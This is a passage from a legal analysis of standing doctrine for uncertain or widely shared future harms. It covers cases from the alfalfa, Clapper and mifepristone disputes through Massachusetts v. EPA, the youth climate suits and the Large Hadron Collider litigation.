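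Their approach would have suited the methyl bromide case. Congress had restricted the chemical because of what ozone loss does to people, so a greater risk of skin cancer would probably have counted as an injury without the court having to calculate the odds. The court could then have gone straight to the question that decided the case, whether the treaty members' decisions were law. The approach offers less guidance when a danger is new and no statute addresses it, because the judge then has to decide which risks count using only older, more general law, such as nuisance.

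## Genetically modified alfalfa (2010): spending money now to avoid a later harm

In the methyl bromide case, NRDC argued that its members would need extra protection from the sun, and Judge Randolph thought such precautions were irrational given the odds he had calculated. Four years later, the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from farmers who grew conventional alfalfa. They would have to spend money to protect their crops from a genetically engineered variety. The Court counted that expense as an injury, even if the engineered gene never reached their fields. It has since clarified that such spending counts only if it responds to a substantial risk.

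### The growers and the bees

Roundup Ready alfalfa is a Monsanto crop with an added gene that lets it survive the weedkiller Roundup. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of the Department of Agriculture that guards against plant pests, stopped regulating the crop in 2005, so farmers could plant it freely. Conventional seed growers and environmental groups sued. The trial judge found that APHIS had violated NEPA by not preparing a full environmental study before it deregulated the crop. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* reports that Monsanto and the government did not dispute that finding on appeal, but they challenged the judge's order against planting the crop.

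The growers feared that their neighbors would plant the new alfalfa and that bees would carry its pollen into their fields. They had evidence for each step. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), a surveillance case in which the justices returned to the growers' evidence, describes what they showed:

- farmers were already planting the engineered seed in all the major areas that produce alfalfa seed;
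- the bees that pollinate alfalfa range at least two to ten miles;
- the seed farms were close enough together for bees to fly between them.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for seven justices in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), held that the growers had an injury because they would have to test their crops for the gene, take steps to keep it out, and secure a supply of conventional seed. They would bear these costs "even if their crops are not actually infected". A grower whose customers want conventional alfalfa needs to know what she is selling, so she has to take precautions before she knows whether bees will carry the gene into her crop.

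The growers' evidence established causation. The decision to deregulate allowed the planting, which created a significant risk that the gene would spread. The neighbors still had to choose to plant, but that choice was predictable because many farmers had already made it. The injury was also redressable, because an order stopping or limiting the planting would reduce both the risk and the need for precautions.

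Monsanto also needed standing, because it brought the appeal. It easily showed standing, as *Lujan* would suggest, because the trial judge's order stopped it from selling its product.

### Why the growers lost their injunction

The trial judge had set aside the deregulation, which took the crop off the market again. He had also banned APHIS from even partly deregulating the crop before finishing the study, and had banned almost all new planting nationwide. The Supreme Court reversed both bans by seven votes to one.

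Alito reasoned, as quoted in Biofortified's *Supreme Court decides on alfalfa case* (2010), that the growers did not need the injunctions yet. Nobody could plant the crop unless APHIS acted again, and a partial deregulation "need not cause respondents any injury at all". APHIS might, for example, allow planting only in places so far from the growers' fields that the risk was close to zero. If it allowed something more dangerous, the growers could sue again.

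Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, doubting that the trial judge had forbidden every partial deregulation. According to *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), he also stressed that APHIS had little ability to monitor or enforce limits on planting, and that contamination could ruin farmers' livelihoods for years. This is a serious objection, because limits on planting protect the growers only if farmers follow them. But the majority had a point about timing, since APHIS had not yet settled on any limits for a court to judge.

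Both sides claimed to have won. A Monsanto manager called the decision "exceptionally good news", while the Center for Food Safety, a plaintiff, said it was not close to the victory Monsanto wanted, according to Food Safety News' *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto Case, Lifts GMO Alfalfa Ban*. That headline was misleading because the ruling kept the crop off the market until the government complied with NEPA, as Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Decision in Monsanto case* (2010) explains. APHIS then finished its study and fully deregulated the crop in January 2011.

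The growers could therefore have standing and still not be entitled to the injunction. The Court considered the danger from full deregulation, the decision they had challenged, when it ruled on standing, but only the danger that remained after the trial judge set that decision aside when it ruled on the injunction.

### Clapper: five steps to a wiretap

In 2008, Congress expanded the government's power to monitor communications for foreign intelligence, letting officials target foreigners abroad without showing probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups filed the suit that became *Clapper* the same day. The law did not allow the government to target Americans, but the plaintiffs often called or emailed people abroad who seemed likely targets, such as the relatives of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

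They lost by five votes to four. Alito, again writing for the majority, said that their fear would come true only if all of the following happened:

1. the government decided to target their foreign contacts;
2. it used the new law to do so, and not one of its other methods;
3. the special court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance approved the government's procedures;
4. the government succeeded in intercepting the contacts' communications;
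5. those communications included some with the plaintiffs.

Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that this one was not. The plaintiffs had no evidence about whom the government was targeting. One journalist said he had "no choice but to assume" that officials might be monitoring his calls, and Alito treated this as proof that the journalist was guessing. The second step also undermined causation, because the government might have intercepted a plaintiff's calls under its older surveillance powers.

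Alito qualified the "certainly impending" standard in footnote 5. He wrote that the Court's cases do not always require a plaintiff to show that harm is "literally certain", and that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, which may lead people to reasonably spend money to avoid it. He cited *Monsanto* as an example. He did not decide whether the two standards differ, because he thought the plaintiffs failed both. In 2014 the Court treated a substantial risk as an alternative way to show a future injury.

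Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the government would very likely intercept the plaintiffs' communications. They discussed terrorism with people the government had both the motive and the means to monitor. Under the old law, it had already intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one lawyer's client. The surveillance court's approval seemed especially easy to predict. In 2011 the government made 1,676 applications and withdrew two, and the court approved the other 1,674, modifying 30 of them. Breyer also asked whether a judge would turn away homeowners threatened by a dam because the risk of a flood was 60% rather than 90%.

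Breyer's account of the odds seems more realistic. A five-step chain can still be likely. If each step has a 95% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 77% chance. Alito did not estimate these probabilities. His stronger point was that the plaintiffs had to prove their case with specific facts, and they had few about how officials would use the new law.

### Why the plaintiffs' precautions did not count

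The *Clapper* plaintiffs also relied on the steps they had taken to escape surveillance. They avoided some calls and emails, spoke in generalities, and said they would have to travel to meet people. A federal appeals court had accepted these burdens as a present injury because it found their fear of surveillance reasonable.

Alito rejected this argument, writing that plaintiffs cannot "manufacture standing" by harming themselves out of fear of a hypothetical danger. Otherwise, someone who could not show a likely injury could gain standing just by buying a plane ticket. He added that many of the precautions would have made sense before Congress passed the new law in 2008. The lawyer whose client's calls the government had intercepted, for example, already had a reason to be careful.

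The growers and the *Clapper* plaintiffs both spent money because of something they feared. The difference is in the facts behind the fear:

| | Alfalfa growers | *Clapper* plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Had the threatening activity begun? | Yes, farmers were planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-growing areas | They had no evidence that the government was targeting their contacts under the new law |
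| What still had to happen? | Bees had to carry pollen a distance they normally fly | Officials and judges had to make several decisions, and the interception had to succeed |
| Did the challenged decision create the need for precautions? | Yes, it put the engineered crop in nearby fields | Not clearly, because older surveillance powers gave them a similar reason to be careful |

Breyer, who had not taken part in *Monsanto*, saw no significant difference. He thought the Court had relied on the growers' present costs without deciding how likely contamination was. The phrase "even if their crops are not actually infected" gives his reading some support. But Alito, who wrote both opinions, said that the growers' standing depended on their evidence of the risk. Breyer's reading would also make it hard to explain why paying to avoid a very unlikely danger would not be enough for standing.

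Alito's approach makes standing harder to prove when the activity a plaintiff fears is secret. Unlike a grower, who can find out what her neighbors have planted, a journalist cannot find out whom the government is monitoring. Someone suggested at oral argument that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. Alito rejected this because plaintiffs have to prove their own standing, and because a terrorist could otherwise learn whether he was a target by filing a lawsuit. The second reason is specific to surveillance, but the first would also apply to a plaintiff who cannot find out what a private laboratory is doing.

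Spending money to avoid a harm can help a plaintiff establish standing even if she must also show a substantial risk of that harm. The spending is a loss that has already begun and has a dollar amount, and it makes a widely shared danger more personal to her. It might also count as the separate injury that *TransUnion* requires for damages. Companies that pay to defend themselves against AI-driven attacks could try the same argument.

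### Could a small chance of a huge loss be enough?

Footnote 5 does not explain how to tell when a risk is substantial. In *Standing Uncertainty*, Sand proposes using expected value, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose a grower has a 2% chance of losing a seed crop worth $500,000, which is an expected loss of $10,000. Spending $3,000 on precautions that halve the chance would be reasonable, because it would reduce her expected loss by $5,000.

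This proposal would help people who fear an unlikely disaster, because a large enough loss can make up for low odds. It also fits Alito's remark that people may reasonably spend money in response to a substantial risk. But it has no obvious limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion dollars is an expected loss of $1,000, and a judge could not reliably check either number. The Court has not adopted the proposal, and Alito referred to a substantial risk "that the harm will occur", which suggests that the probability matters most.

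### The mifepristone doctors

The doctors who challenged the FDA's looser rules on mifepristone in 2024 also relied on a chain of events. The FDA had extended the drug's use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten and dropped the requirement to see a doctor in person. The doctors expected that more women would have complications and that some would come to them for emergency care.

The plaintiffs claimed, among other things, that they might have to take part in an abortion against their consciences. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this would be a concrete injury. But federal law lets doctors refuse, which broke the chain of causation between the FDA's actions and that injury. The plaintiffs also could not name any doctor who had been forced to take part since the FDA approved the drug in 2000.

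The doctors also said that treating these patients would take time from others, expose the doctors to lawsuits and perhaps raise their insurance costs. Kavanaugh found no evidence that the FDA's changes had sent more patients to these doctors, or that any of the doctors had been sued or charged more for insurance. He also thought the chain of events from the FDA's changes to these harms was too long, as in his example of the speed limit, so better evidence would not have been enough.

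This goes further than *Clapper*, where the plaintiffs' main problem was a lack of proof. Kavanaugh did accept that people affected by the regulation of someone else could still have standing, including a company's competitors and customers, people who use a public forest, and the owners of neighboring property. The alfalfa growers would fit easily in that group, since the danger was to their own crops.

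### How the Court narrowed Havens

The medical associations said that the money they spent opposing the FDA left less for other work. They relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the housing group's suit against a landlord who had lied about vacant apartments. The group had used staff time and money to respond to the discrimination. Advocacy organizations later cited the decision as a basis for suing whenever a defendant's conduct made them divert resources.

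Kavanaugh rejected that reading, saying it would let every organization in the country challenge almost any federal policy by spending "a single dollar" to oppose it. He compared the housing group to a shop that sues a manufacturer for supplying defective goods. The landlord had interfered with the group's "core business activities" by hampering its counseling service, while the FDA had done nothing similar to the medical associations.

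The associations' spending also differed from the growers' because testing a seed crop helps protect it from contamination, while petitioning the FDA does not protect a medical association from anything the FDA is about to do to it.

Commentators disagree about how much of *Havens* is left. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argued that the Court had in effect abandoned it. National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update* said the Court had only clarified it, though groups might now find it harder to sue. Both are partly right. A housing group that was told the same lies as the one in *Havens* could still sue, but a group that only moved money from one campaign to another could not. California's courts are more willing to accept diverted resources as a basis for standing.

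The new line may be hard to draw, because Kavanaugh did not define "core business activity." Many groups both campaign and provide services, and they now have a reason to emphasize the services. A group with a legal right to information could also still argue that losing it was an injury, because the associations in this case had not claimed that any law entitled them to information from the FDA.

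### Bost (2026): paying people to watch the count

The Supreme Court returned to precautionary spending in January 2026, in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*. Illinois counts mail ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day if voters sent them in time. Michael Bost, a Republican congressman, argued that federal law forbids this. He said he would have to keep his campaign running for two more weeks and send people to watch the count. A federal appeals court had found that he lacked standing. It noted that he had won his last election with 75% of the vote, and said he was spending the money to avoid a hypothetical defeat.

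The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two, but only two of the seven based standing on the spending. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for five justices that a candidate has a personal stake in the rules for counting votes in his own election, even if they cost him neither votes nor money. He compared Bost to a sprinter who learns that a 100-meter race will now be 105 meters. The decision covers only candidates' challenges to vote-counting rules, so it does little to help people who want to sue over a dangerous technology.

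Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, objected to a special rule for candidates. She thought Bost had standing for the same reason as the alfalfa growers. He had said that late ballots often have problems such as missing signatures and that officials might accept defective ones in bulk if nobody was watching. In her view, paying poll watchers was a reasonable way to reduce a substantial risk to his election and his reputation. She also noted that the case was still at an early stage.

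Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined in dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought Bost's case was much closer to *Clapper*. Illinois would certainly apply its deadline to his next election, but nobody knew whether that would hurt him. He had not even alleged that the late ballots were likely to favor his opponent. The growers, by contrast, had shown a "reasonable probability" that the engineered gene would reach their crops.

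Jackson's comparison seems the better one. Barrett was right that Bost did not yet have to prove anything, but he still had to allege facts that made the harm likely, and his landslide victory suggested that it was unlikely. Roberts also described Barrett's view of the risk as conjecture. He objected that her approach would let a candidate sue if he paid his poll watchers a penny but not if he used volunteers. This objection is weaker, because the Court had accepted in *SCRAP* that a trifling injury can be enough. A campaign that sends its volunteers to watch a count also loses their help with other work.

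SCOTUSblog suggested that Barrett's opinion strengthens the case for reading *Clapper* narrowly, or even overlooking it, and noted that Alito himself had recently complained that lower courts were reading *Clapper* too strictly. Courts may well become more willing to accept a substantial risk instead of a "certainly impending" injury. But the rule on spending looks secure, because Roberts, Barrett and Jackson all accepted that a plaintiff's precautions must respond to a substantial risk, though they disagreed about whether Bost faced one.

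## Massachusetts v. EPA (2007): states as plaintiffs and partial remedies

In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Massachusetts had standing to challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Climate change affects nearly everyone, and American cars cause only a small part of it, but the state was losing its own coastline and a court order could help slow the loss. Young people who later sued the federal government over climate change were denied standing.

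### The refusal and the coastline

The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the agency's judgment, contributes to pollution likely to endanger public health or welfare. In 1999, 19 private organizations asked the EPA to use this power to regulate carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. After receiving more than 50,000 public comments, the agency refused in 2003. It said the Act gave it no authority over climate change and that regulation would be unwise even if it did. It argued that scientists had not "unequivocally established" what was causing global warming, and that new rules for American cars might make it harder for the President to persuade developing countries to cut their own emissions.

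Twelve states and several local governments and environmental groups challenged the refusal. They lost in the D.C. Circuit, where Judge Sentelle thought they had no standing because global warming harms humanity at large.

Justice Stevens, writing for the Supreme Court majority, needed to find only one plaintiff with standing, and he focused on Massachusetts. The state owned much of its coast, including about 53 parks, beaches and wildlife areas. According to its sworn statements, global warming had raised sea levels by 10 to 20 centimeters during the twentieth century, the sea had begun to take the state's land, and repairs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Stevens said that the state's stake in its property was no smaller because other people faced similar losses.

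On causation, the EPA accepted a link between human greenhouse gas emissions and warming but argued that its refusal to regulate added too little to matter. Stevens answered that American transportation had emitted more than 1.7 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. As a country, it would have been the third-largest emitter, behind the European Union and China.

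The EPA also argued that new standards would do no good, because growing emissions from China and India would probably cancel out any American reduction. Stevens replied that a reduction would slow the growth of world emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere". A plaintiff has to show that winning would relieve a distinct injury, not every injury. Agencies usually deal with large problems in small steps, and the EPA's argument would have prevented anyone from challenging a small step in court. Stevens added that the EPA was already promoting voluntary cuts, which it presumably would not do if it thought they had no effect.

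The Court's acceptance of incremental redress is the most useful part of the decision for people who fear a danger with many sources. Stevens wrote that the risk of catastrophe, "though remote, is nevertheless real", and in a footnote he quoted an appeals court's view that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability needed for standing. That goes further than Judge Randolph's remark in the methyl bromide case that severity might matter. But Massachusetts said it was already losing land, so the Court did not have to decide whether the risk of a remote catastrophe alone would be enough.

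The state's victory was also partial because the Court did not order the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases. It held that these gases are air pollutants under the Act and that the agency had given improper reasons for refusing to decide whether they endanger the public. The EPA found in 2009 that they do, and in 2025 it moved to rescind that finding.

### A right to petition, a coastline and a state

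Stevens relied on several features of the case without saying which of them were essential.

Congress had allowed anyone whose petition the EPA rejects, not only states, to ask a court to review the rejection. Stevens treated this as a procedural right of the kind *Lujan* describes in footnote 7, so Massachusetts needed to show only "some possibility" that the agency would reconsider.

Massachusetts also owned land. That made its injury concrete and particularized, as it would for a private person with a house on the beach.

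Finally, Stevens said that a state is entitled to "special solicitude" when a court considers its standing. He relied on *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), in which Georgia sued over fumes from copper works across the border. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state has an interest "in all the earth and air within its domain", separate from its citizens' ownership of the land. Stevens added that states gave up some of their powers when they joined the Union. Massachusetts cannot invade Rhode Island to make it cut emissions or negotiate a climate treaty with China, and federal law may prevent it from regulating cars itself. Since the federal government now holds these powers, he thought a state should be able to insist that the government use them as Congress directed.

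A private landowner with an eroding beach and a rejected petition would differ from Massachusetts only in not being a state, and would have a reasonable argument for standing. The case, like footnote 7, is much less useful against a private company, but an AI safety advocate tried to use it against OpenAI in 2025.

### Roberts's dissent

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito, thought the majority had changed the rules because Massachusetts could not meet the ordinary ones. The Clean Air Act provision on court review treated states and private parties alike. In his view, *Tennessee Copper* was about remedies. Georgia could get an injunction where a private landowner would have had to accept money for the damage, but nobody had doubted that the landowners were injured too. Roberts also pointed out that none of the parties had cited the case.

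In dissent, Chief Justice Roberts also found the majority's reasoning inconsistent. The majority gave Massachusetts special treatment as a sovereign, but the injury it found was to the state's interest as a landowner, which is much like any other owner's.

Roberts then applied the usual test to the loss of land. In the plaintiffs' 43 declarations, he found only one statement, made without support, that climate change was already raising the sea on the Massachusetts coast, and its author also blamed sinking land. He found the predictions weak too. One expert expected the sea to rise 20 to 70 centimeters by 2100, but the computer model used to map the threatened land had an average error of about 30 centimeters and a maximum error of 70. Roberts wrote that accepting such a century-long forecast made the imminence requirement "utterly toothless".

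Roberts also thought the emissions at stake were smaller than the majority suggested. American vehicles produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide but only 4% of all greenhouse gases, and the standards would apply only to new vehicles. If the standards eventually cut American vehicle emissions by a quarter, for example, the world's greenhouse gas emissions would fall by about 1%. Given the complexity of the climate, Roberts saw no way to trace the loss of particular land to so small a share.

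Roberts summed up the majority's view as "Every little bit helps, so Massachusetts can sue over any little bit." His main objection to incremental redress was that the remedy has to match the injury. The majority had shown that regulation might reduce emissions, but the injury was lost land, and he thought it pure conjecture that new standards would save any. About 80% of greenhouse gas emissions came from other countries. The plaintiffs' experts predicted that those countries would probably adopt cleaner American technology, but Roberts called that prediction fanciful.

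Stevens replied that the state did not have to identify the exact boundaries of the land it would lose. That seems right, since a rising sea will take some of a low coast even if nobody can map the new shoreline precisely. Roberts is more persuasive about special solicitude, because Stevens never explained which part of the test it relaxed. On redress, Roberts's approach would oddly mean that if a hundred sources each contributed 1% of a harm, a plaintiff could not sue over any of them, although together they caused all of it. But Stevens gave no minimum, so a judge cannot tell from his approach when a contribution is too small.

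### Suing for a state's residents

A state can also sue as *parens patriae* ("parent of the country") to protect its residents. In the leading case, *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico accused apple growers in Virginia of illegally favoring foreign workers over Puerto Ricans. The Supreme Court treated Puerto Rico like a state for this purpose and let the suit proceed, although fewer than a thousand jobs were at stake. It held that a state has a "quasi-sovereign" interest in its residents' health and well-being, both physical and economic, and in their fair treatment within the federal system.

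The state must be more than a stand-in for particular private parties. Under *Snapp*, one helpful sign is that the state would probably try to address the injury through legislation if it could. A danger to public health easily qualifies. Roberts argued in 2007 that the state must still show that its residents are themselves injured, so in his view *parens patriae* adds a requirement to the usual test rather than replacing it.

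The Court has said since 1923 that a state generally cannot sue the federal government as *parens patriae*, because the federal government represents the same citizens. Stevens answered that Massachusetts was asserting its own rights under the Clean Air Act, not trying to shield its residents from a federal law. A state therefore has a simpler path against a private company than against a federal agency. State attorneys general can also enforce state law in state court.

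The Supreme Court took a more cautious view of state standing in *United States v. Texas* (2023). Texas and Louisiana complained that the Biden administration was arresting too few of the immigrants whom federal law required it to arrest, which raised the states' spending on prisons and public services. Eight justices held that the states lacked standing. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, relied on a 1973 case in which a mother wanted a prosecutor to charge her child's father, and said that courts have not traditionally let one party sue to make the government arrest or prosecute another. He distinguished *Massachusetts* because it involved a petition that a statute allowed.

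Kavanaugh also warned that federal policies often have indirect effects on state budgets, and that a claim based only on such effects is weaker. Otherwise a state could challenge almost any federal policy. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, went further and suggested that lower courts stop relying on special solicitude. Alito, the only dissenter, thought *Massachusetts* supported the states. In the title of an article on environmental suits by states, Myers and Smith (2024) ask whether states now face "special hostility".

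Lower courts had already turned states away in suits over climate policy. In 2022 and 2023, two federal appeals courts dismissed challenges by Republican-led states to President Biden's order that agencies count the "social cost" of greenhouse gases, a dollar estimate of the damage from emissions. The plaintiffs feared expensive new regulations, but the judges could not tell whether any agency would use the estimate in a way that hurt the states.

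### Hawaii: the federal government lacks standing

The federal government must also show standing when it is the plaintiff. In April 2025 Hawaii announced that it would sue oil companies in state court over climate change. Two days later, the day before Hawaii filed, the United States asked a federal judge to block the suit.

A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the federal government's suit in *United States v. State of Hawaii* (2026) on April 15, 2026. The government said that Hawaii's case would harm federal sovereignty, commerce and energy policy, but it did not identify an oil lease, a regulation or a foreign relationship that would suffer. Its theory required the judge to predict Hawaii's claims, a win for Hawaii, the companies' reaction, and damage to federal interests from that reaction. She also saw no basis for ordering a state court to stop hearing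 a case between other parties.

The government's first prediction, that Hawaii would try to regulate emissions, was wrong, because Hawaii instead accused the companies of deceptive marketing. The government declined the judge's offer to let it amend its complaint, and she found that Hawaii's actual claims would not have given the government standing anyway.

A federal judge in Michigan had reached a similar result in January 2026. The Justice Department still sued Minnesota on May 4 over that state's climate case, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit*. Despite these rulings, the oil companies can still argue in their own defense that federal law overrides a state's claims, and Maryland's supreme court has accepted that argument.

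### Juliana: injured, but without a remedy

In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people tried to hold the federal government responsible for climate change as a whole. They said the government had violated their constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life" by promoting fossil fuels for more than 50 years. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the case in 2020.

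The court agreed that some of them had concrete and particularized injuries. One had left her home on the Navajo Reservation because of water shortages, and another had repeatedly fled floods at his home on the coast. The court also found enough evidence of causation to go to trial. The United States had produced over 25% of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012, and about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters. The same court had rejected an earlier suit over five oil refineries because their effect on the climate was too small to detect.

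The plaintiffs lost by two votes to one on redressability, which the Ninth Circuit divides into whether an order would help and whether a court has the power to issue it. They wanted the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove carbon dioxide from the air. Their own experts said ending federal support for fossil fuels would not be enough and the country needed to transform its energy system. Judge Andrew Hurwitz wrote that a court would have to decide whether the plan was adequate and supervise it for decades. He concluded, "reluctantly", that these decisions belonged to Congress and the President.

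Hurwitz doubted that an order would help much in any case. The plaintiffs cited *Massachusetts* to argue that slowing the harm was enough, but he answered that they were not a state and had no procedural right.

Judge Josephine Staton, in dissent, compared the government to one that shuts down the country's only defenses as an asteroid approaches. She thought even delaying the harm would be valuable, because the climate was near a point of no return and "these final drops matter". She also had a good answer on *Massachusetts*. The procedural right there removed the need to prove that the EPA would change its mind, but the Supreme Court separately found that lower emissions would reduce the harm. Hurwitz's concern about the court's power is harder to answer, because an order to reconsider one petition takes far less supervision than an order to remake the energy system.

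Staton based her argument on a constitutional principle against the willful destruction of the nation. Hurwitz replied that the end of the Republic would hurt all citizens equally, so nobody would have the particularized injury that standing requires. This objection could be a serious obstacle for people who fear a national or worldwide catastrophe, but it applies best to a claimed right to the country's survival. A person who would lose her own home or life can still describe a personal injury.

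### Narrower targets in 2026

Later plaintiffs, represented by some of the same lawyers, chose narrower targets. In *G.B. v. USEPA*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on April 9, 2026, eighteen young Californians challenged the way the government compares present costs with future benefits. Agencies "discount" the future, counting a dollar of benefit for less the later it arrives. At the generally recommended rate of 2% a year, $100 of avoided damage 50 years from now counts as about $37 today. The plaintiffs said that discounting discriminated against children and led the EPA to adopt weaker climate rules.

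The court found no injury from discrimination. Children and adults are both consumers today, so a preference for present consumption benefits both. Children may bear more of the later harm because they will live longer, but a larger effect on one group does not prove intent to discriminate.

The government conceded that climate change had injured at least one plaintiff. To connect that injury to discounting, however, the court had to assume that the EPA would consider a new climate rule, discount its benefits and rely on the result. The rule would then have to be weaker as a result, and the extra emissions would have to harm the plaintiffs. The judges thought the first three steps were speculation. The Trump administration had told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas damage unless the law required it, and without that value an agency has nothing to discount. The government's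 retreat from climate regulation therefore made its use of discounting in climate rules harder to challenge.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), 22 young people challenged three executive orders in which President Trump promoted fossil fuels. They said the orders violated their rights to life and liberty, and they also objected to what they called the suppression of climate science, according to ELR's case summary, *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026). They asked the court only to stop the government from carrying out the orders, and did not seek a climate plan like the one in *Juliana*.

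The plaintiffs lost on June 2. The judges held that agencies could take many of the same actions under other laws, so the plaintiffs could not show that the orders would cause the harm or that blocking the orders would prevent it. They did not decide whether the plaintiffs had an injury. The court would also have had to examine hundreds of decisions to find out which ones carried out the orders, and the trial judge had predicted hearings until the end of everyone's "collective lifetimes".

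The decision is unpublished and generally does not bind later courts, but it suggests a practical alternative. The judges said courts normally review agency actions case by case. Massachusetts had challenged one refusal under one statute, so the court could send that decision back to the agency. A young person who lives beside a proposed coal mine might do better to challenge the mine's permit.

In both cases the plaintiffs also asked for a declaration that the government had violated their rights. In *G.B.*, Judge Milan Smith imagined the court issuing one and asked, "now what?" The court refused both requests, as it had in *Juliana*, because a declaration alone would not reduce anyone's injuries.

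### Can anyone sue for future people?

One plaintiff in *Juliana* was "Future Generations", with the climate scientist James Hansen as its guardian. This resembles Christopher Stone's proposal for guardians of forests and rivers. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether people who do not yet exist can sue, because an injury to one living plaintiff was enough and the case failed for another reason.

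The court in *G.B.* found no authority for treating children and future generations as one group. It said that discounting works to the advantage of "all present persons" and the disadvantage of "all future persons". This describes discounting fairly, but it means that the people with the most to lose from the policy were not in court. The EPA acknowledges in its own guidelines that future generations have no voice in making policy.

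Future people would struggle to meet the *Lujan* test, because nobody can identify them and a harm to someone born in 2080 is hard to call imminent. A living child can be identified and can sue over harm to her own later life, but she still has to show that the harm is near and likely enough.

A state may be the best substitute for future generations that existing law provides. It will probably still own its coast in 2100, when most of its present residents will be dead, and in *Massachusetts* the Supreme Court accepted evidence about losses over that period. Holmes's description of a state's interest in its earth and air also suggests that this interest outlasts the current owners. But a state's elected officials decide whether to sue, and they answer to living voters. Ten other states joined *Massachusetts* on the EPA's side.

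## The Large Hadron Collider case (2008–2010): suing over a danger to everyone

In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, in Europe, which they thought might destroy the Earth. The trial judge ruled against them because the United States was not involved enough in the collider to have to prepare an environmental study. The Ninth Circuit also ruled against them, but because they lacked standing. Neither court said that the danger was too widely shared for anyone to sue over it.

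### The collider and the complaint

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometer ring of magnets under the border between France and Switzerland. It smashes beams of subatomic particles into each other so that physicists can study what the collisions produce. CERN, a research organization that had 20 European member states at the time of the case, built and runs it.

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued without a lawyer. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reports that Sancho described himself as a leading researcher in "Time Theory". The Atlantic Legal Foundation, which took the government's side, writes on its page *But the World Might Explode* that their claims largely repeated those of an earlier suit over a collider on Long Island.

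They described three ways the experiments might end the world:

- a runaway fusion reaction could turn the planet into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter;
- a microscopic black hole could swallow it;
- a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, could set off another runaway reaction.

They acknowledged that scientists had competing theories about what the collisions would do. CERN's own safety group had found "no basis for any concerns".

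The defendants were CERN, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, a federal physics laboratory in Illinois. The plaintiffs relied on NEPA, which requires an environmental study only for a "major Federal action". They also cited the European precautionary principle. *Revisiting Precaution in Domestic Climate Change Litigation* (Angstadt, 2025) notes that people often use this principle to justify action on climate change despite scientific uncertainty. The judge rejected the precautionary claim at the hearing because the principle was not part of American law.

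### Why the trial judge dismissed the case

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii looked at how much the United States had paid toward the collider and how much control it had. Federal agencies had contributed $531 million, about 9% of an estimated construction cost of $5.84 billion. Courts had found 10% too little in an earlier case. The agencies also planned to help pay for running the collider, but Gillmor did not count money they had only budgeted.

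The United States had even less control over the collider than its funding might suggest. It had helped build 38 of the roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors. It could attend meetings of CERN's council but could not vote. Gillmor concluded that the collider was not a major federal action, so NEPA did not apply and she had no jurisdiction. She did not rule on the government's other argument, that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

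Gillmor took the plaintiffs seriously, writing that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". But she said Congress had not meant NEPA to bring that debate into federal court. She quoted the Supreme Court's advice in the Three Mile Island case to air policy disagreements through the political process.

Following that advice, voters could have pressed Congress to withhold American funding for the collider, but the United States had no vote on whether CERN turned the machine on.

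### The Ninth Circuit finds every element missing

Wagner appealed. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges affirmed the dismissal in a three-page memorandum that is not precedent. They found that Wagner failed each part of the *Lujan* test, and did not discuss whether the collider was a major federal action.

To show injury, the judges said, even a plaintiff who complains about a missing study must face a "credible threat of harm". They found that Wagner had alleged "at most" that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and that this speculative fear was not enough. They did not explain what would make a threat credible, or whether a more serious harm can qualify at a lower probability. Justice Stevens had suggested in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that it can, and the harm Wagner feared was the destruction of the Earth.

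On causation, they said that CERN had proposed and built the collider and that the United States had no control over it. The destruction of the Earth would therefore be "in no way attributable" to the lack of an American environmental study. Footnote 7 of *Lujan* could not establish causation here, because the agency in Scalia's example decides whether to license the dam. No American official had a similar decision to make about the collider, and the American parts were already in Geneva.

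On redressability, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so it was not a party and no order would affect it. A similar problem arises when an AI company's rivals are outside the court's reach.

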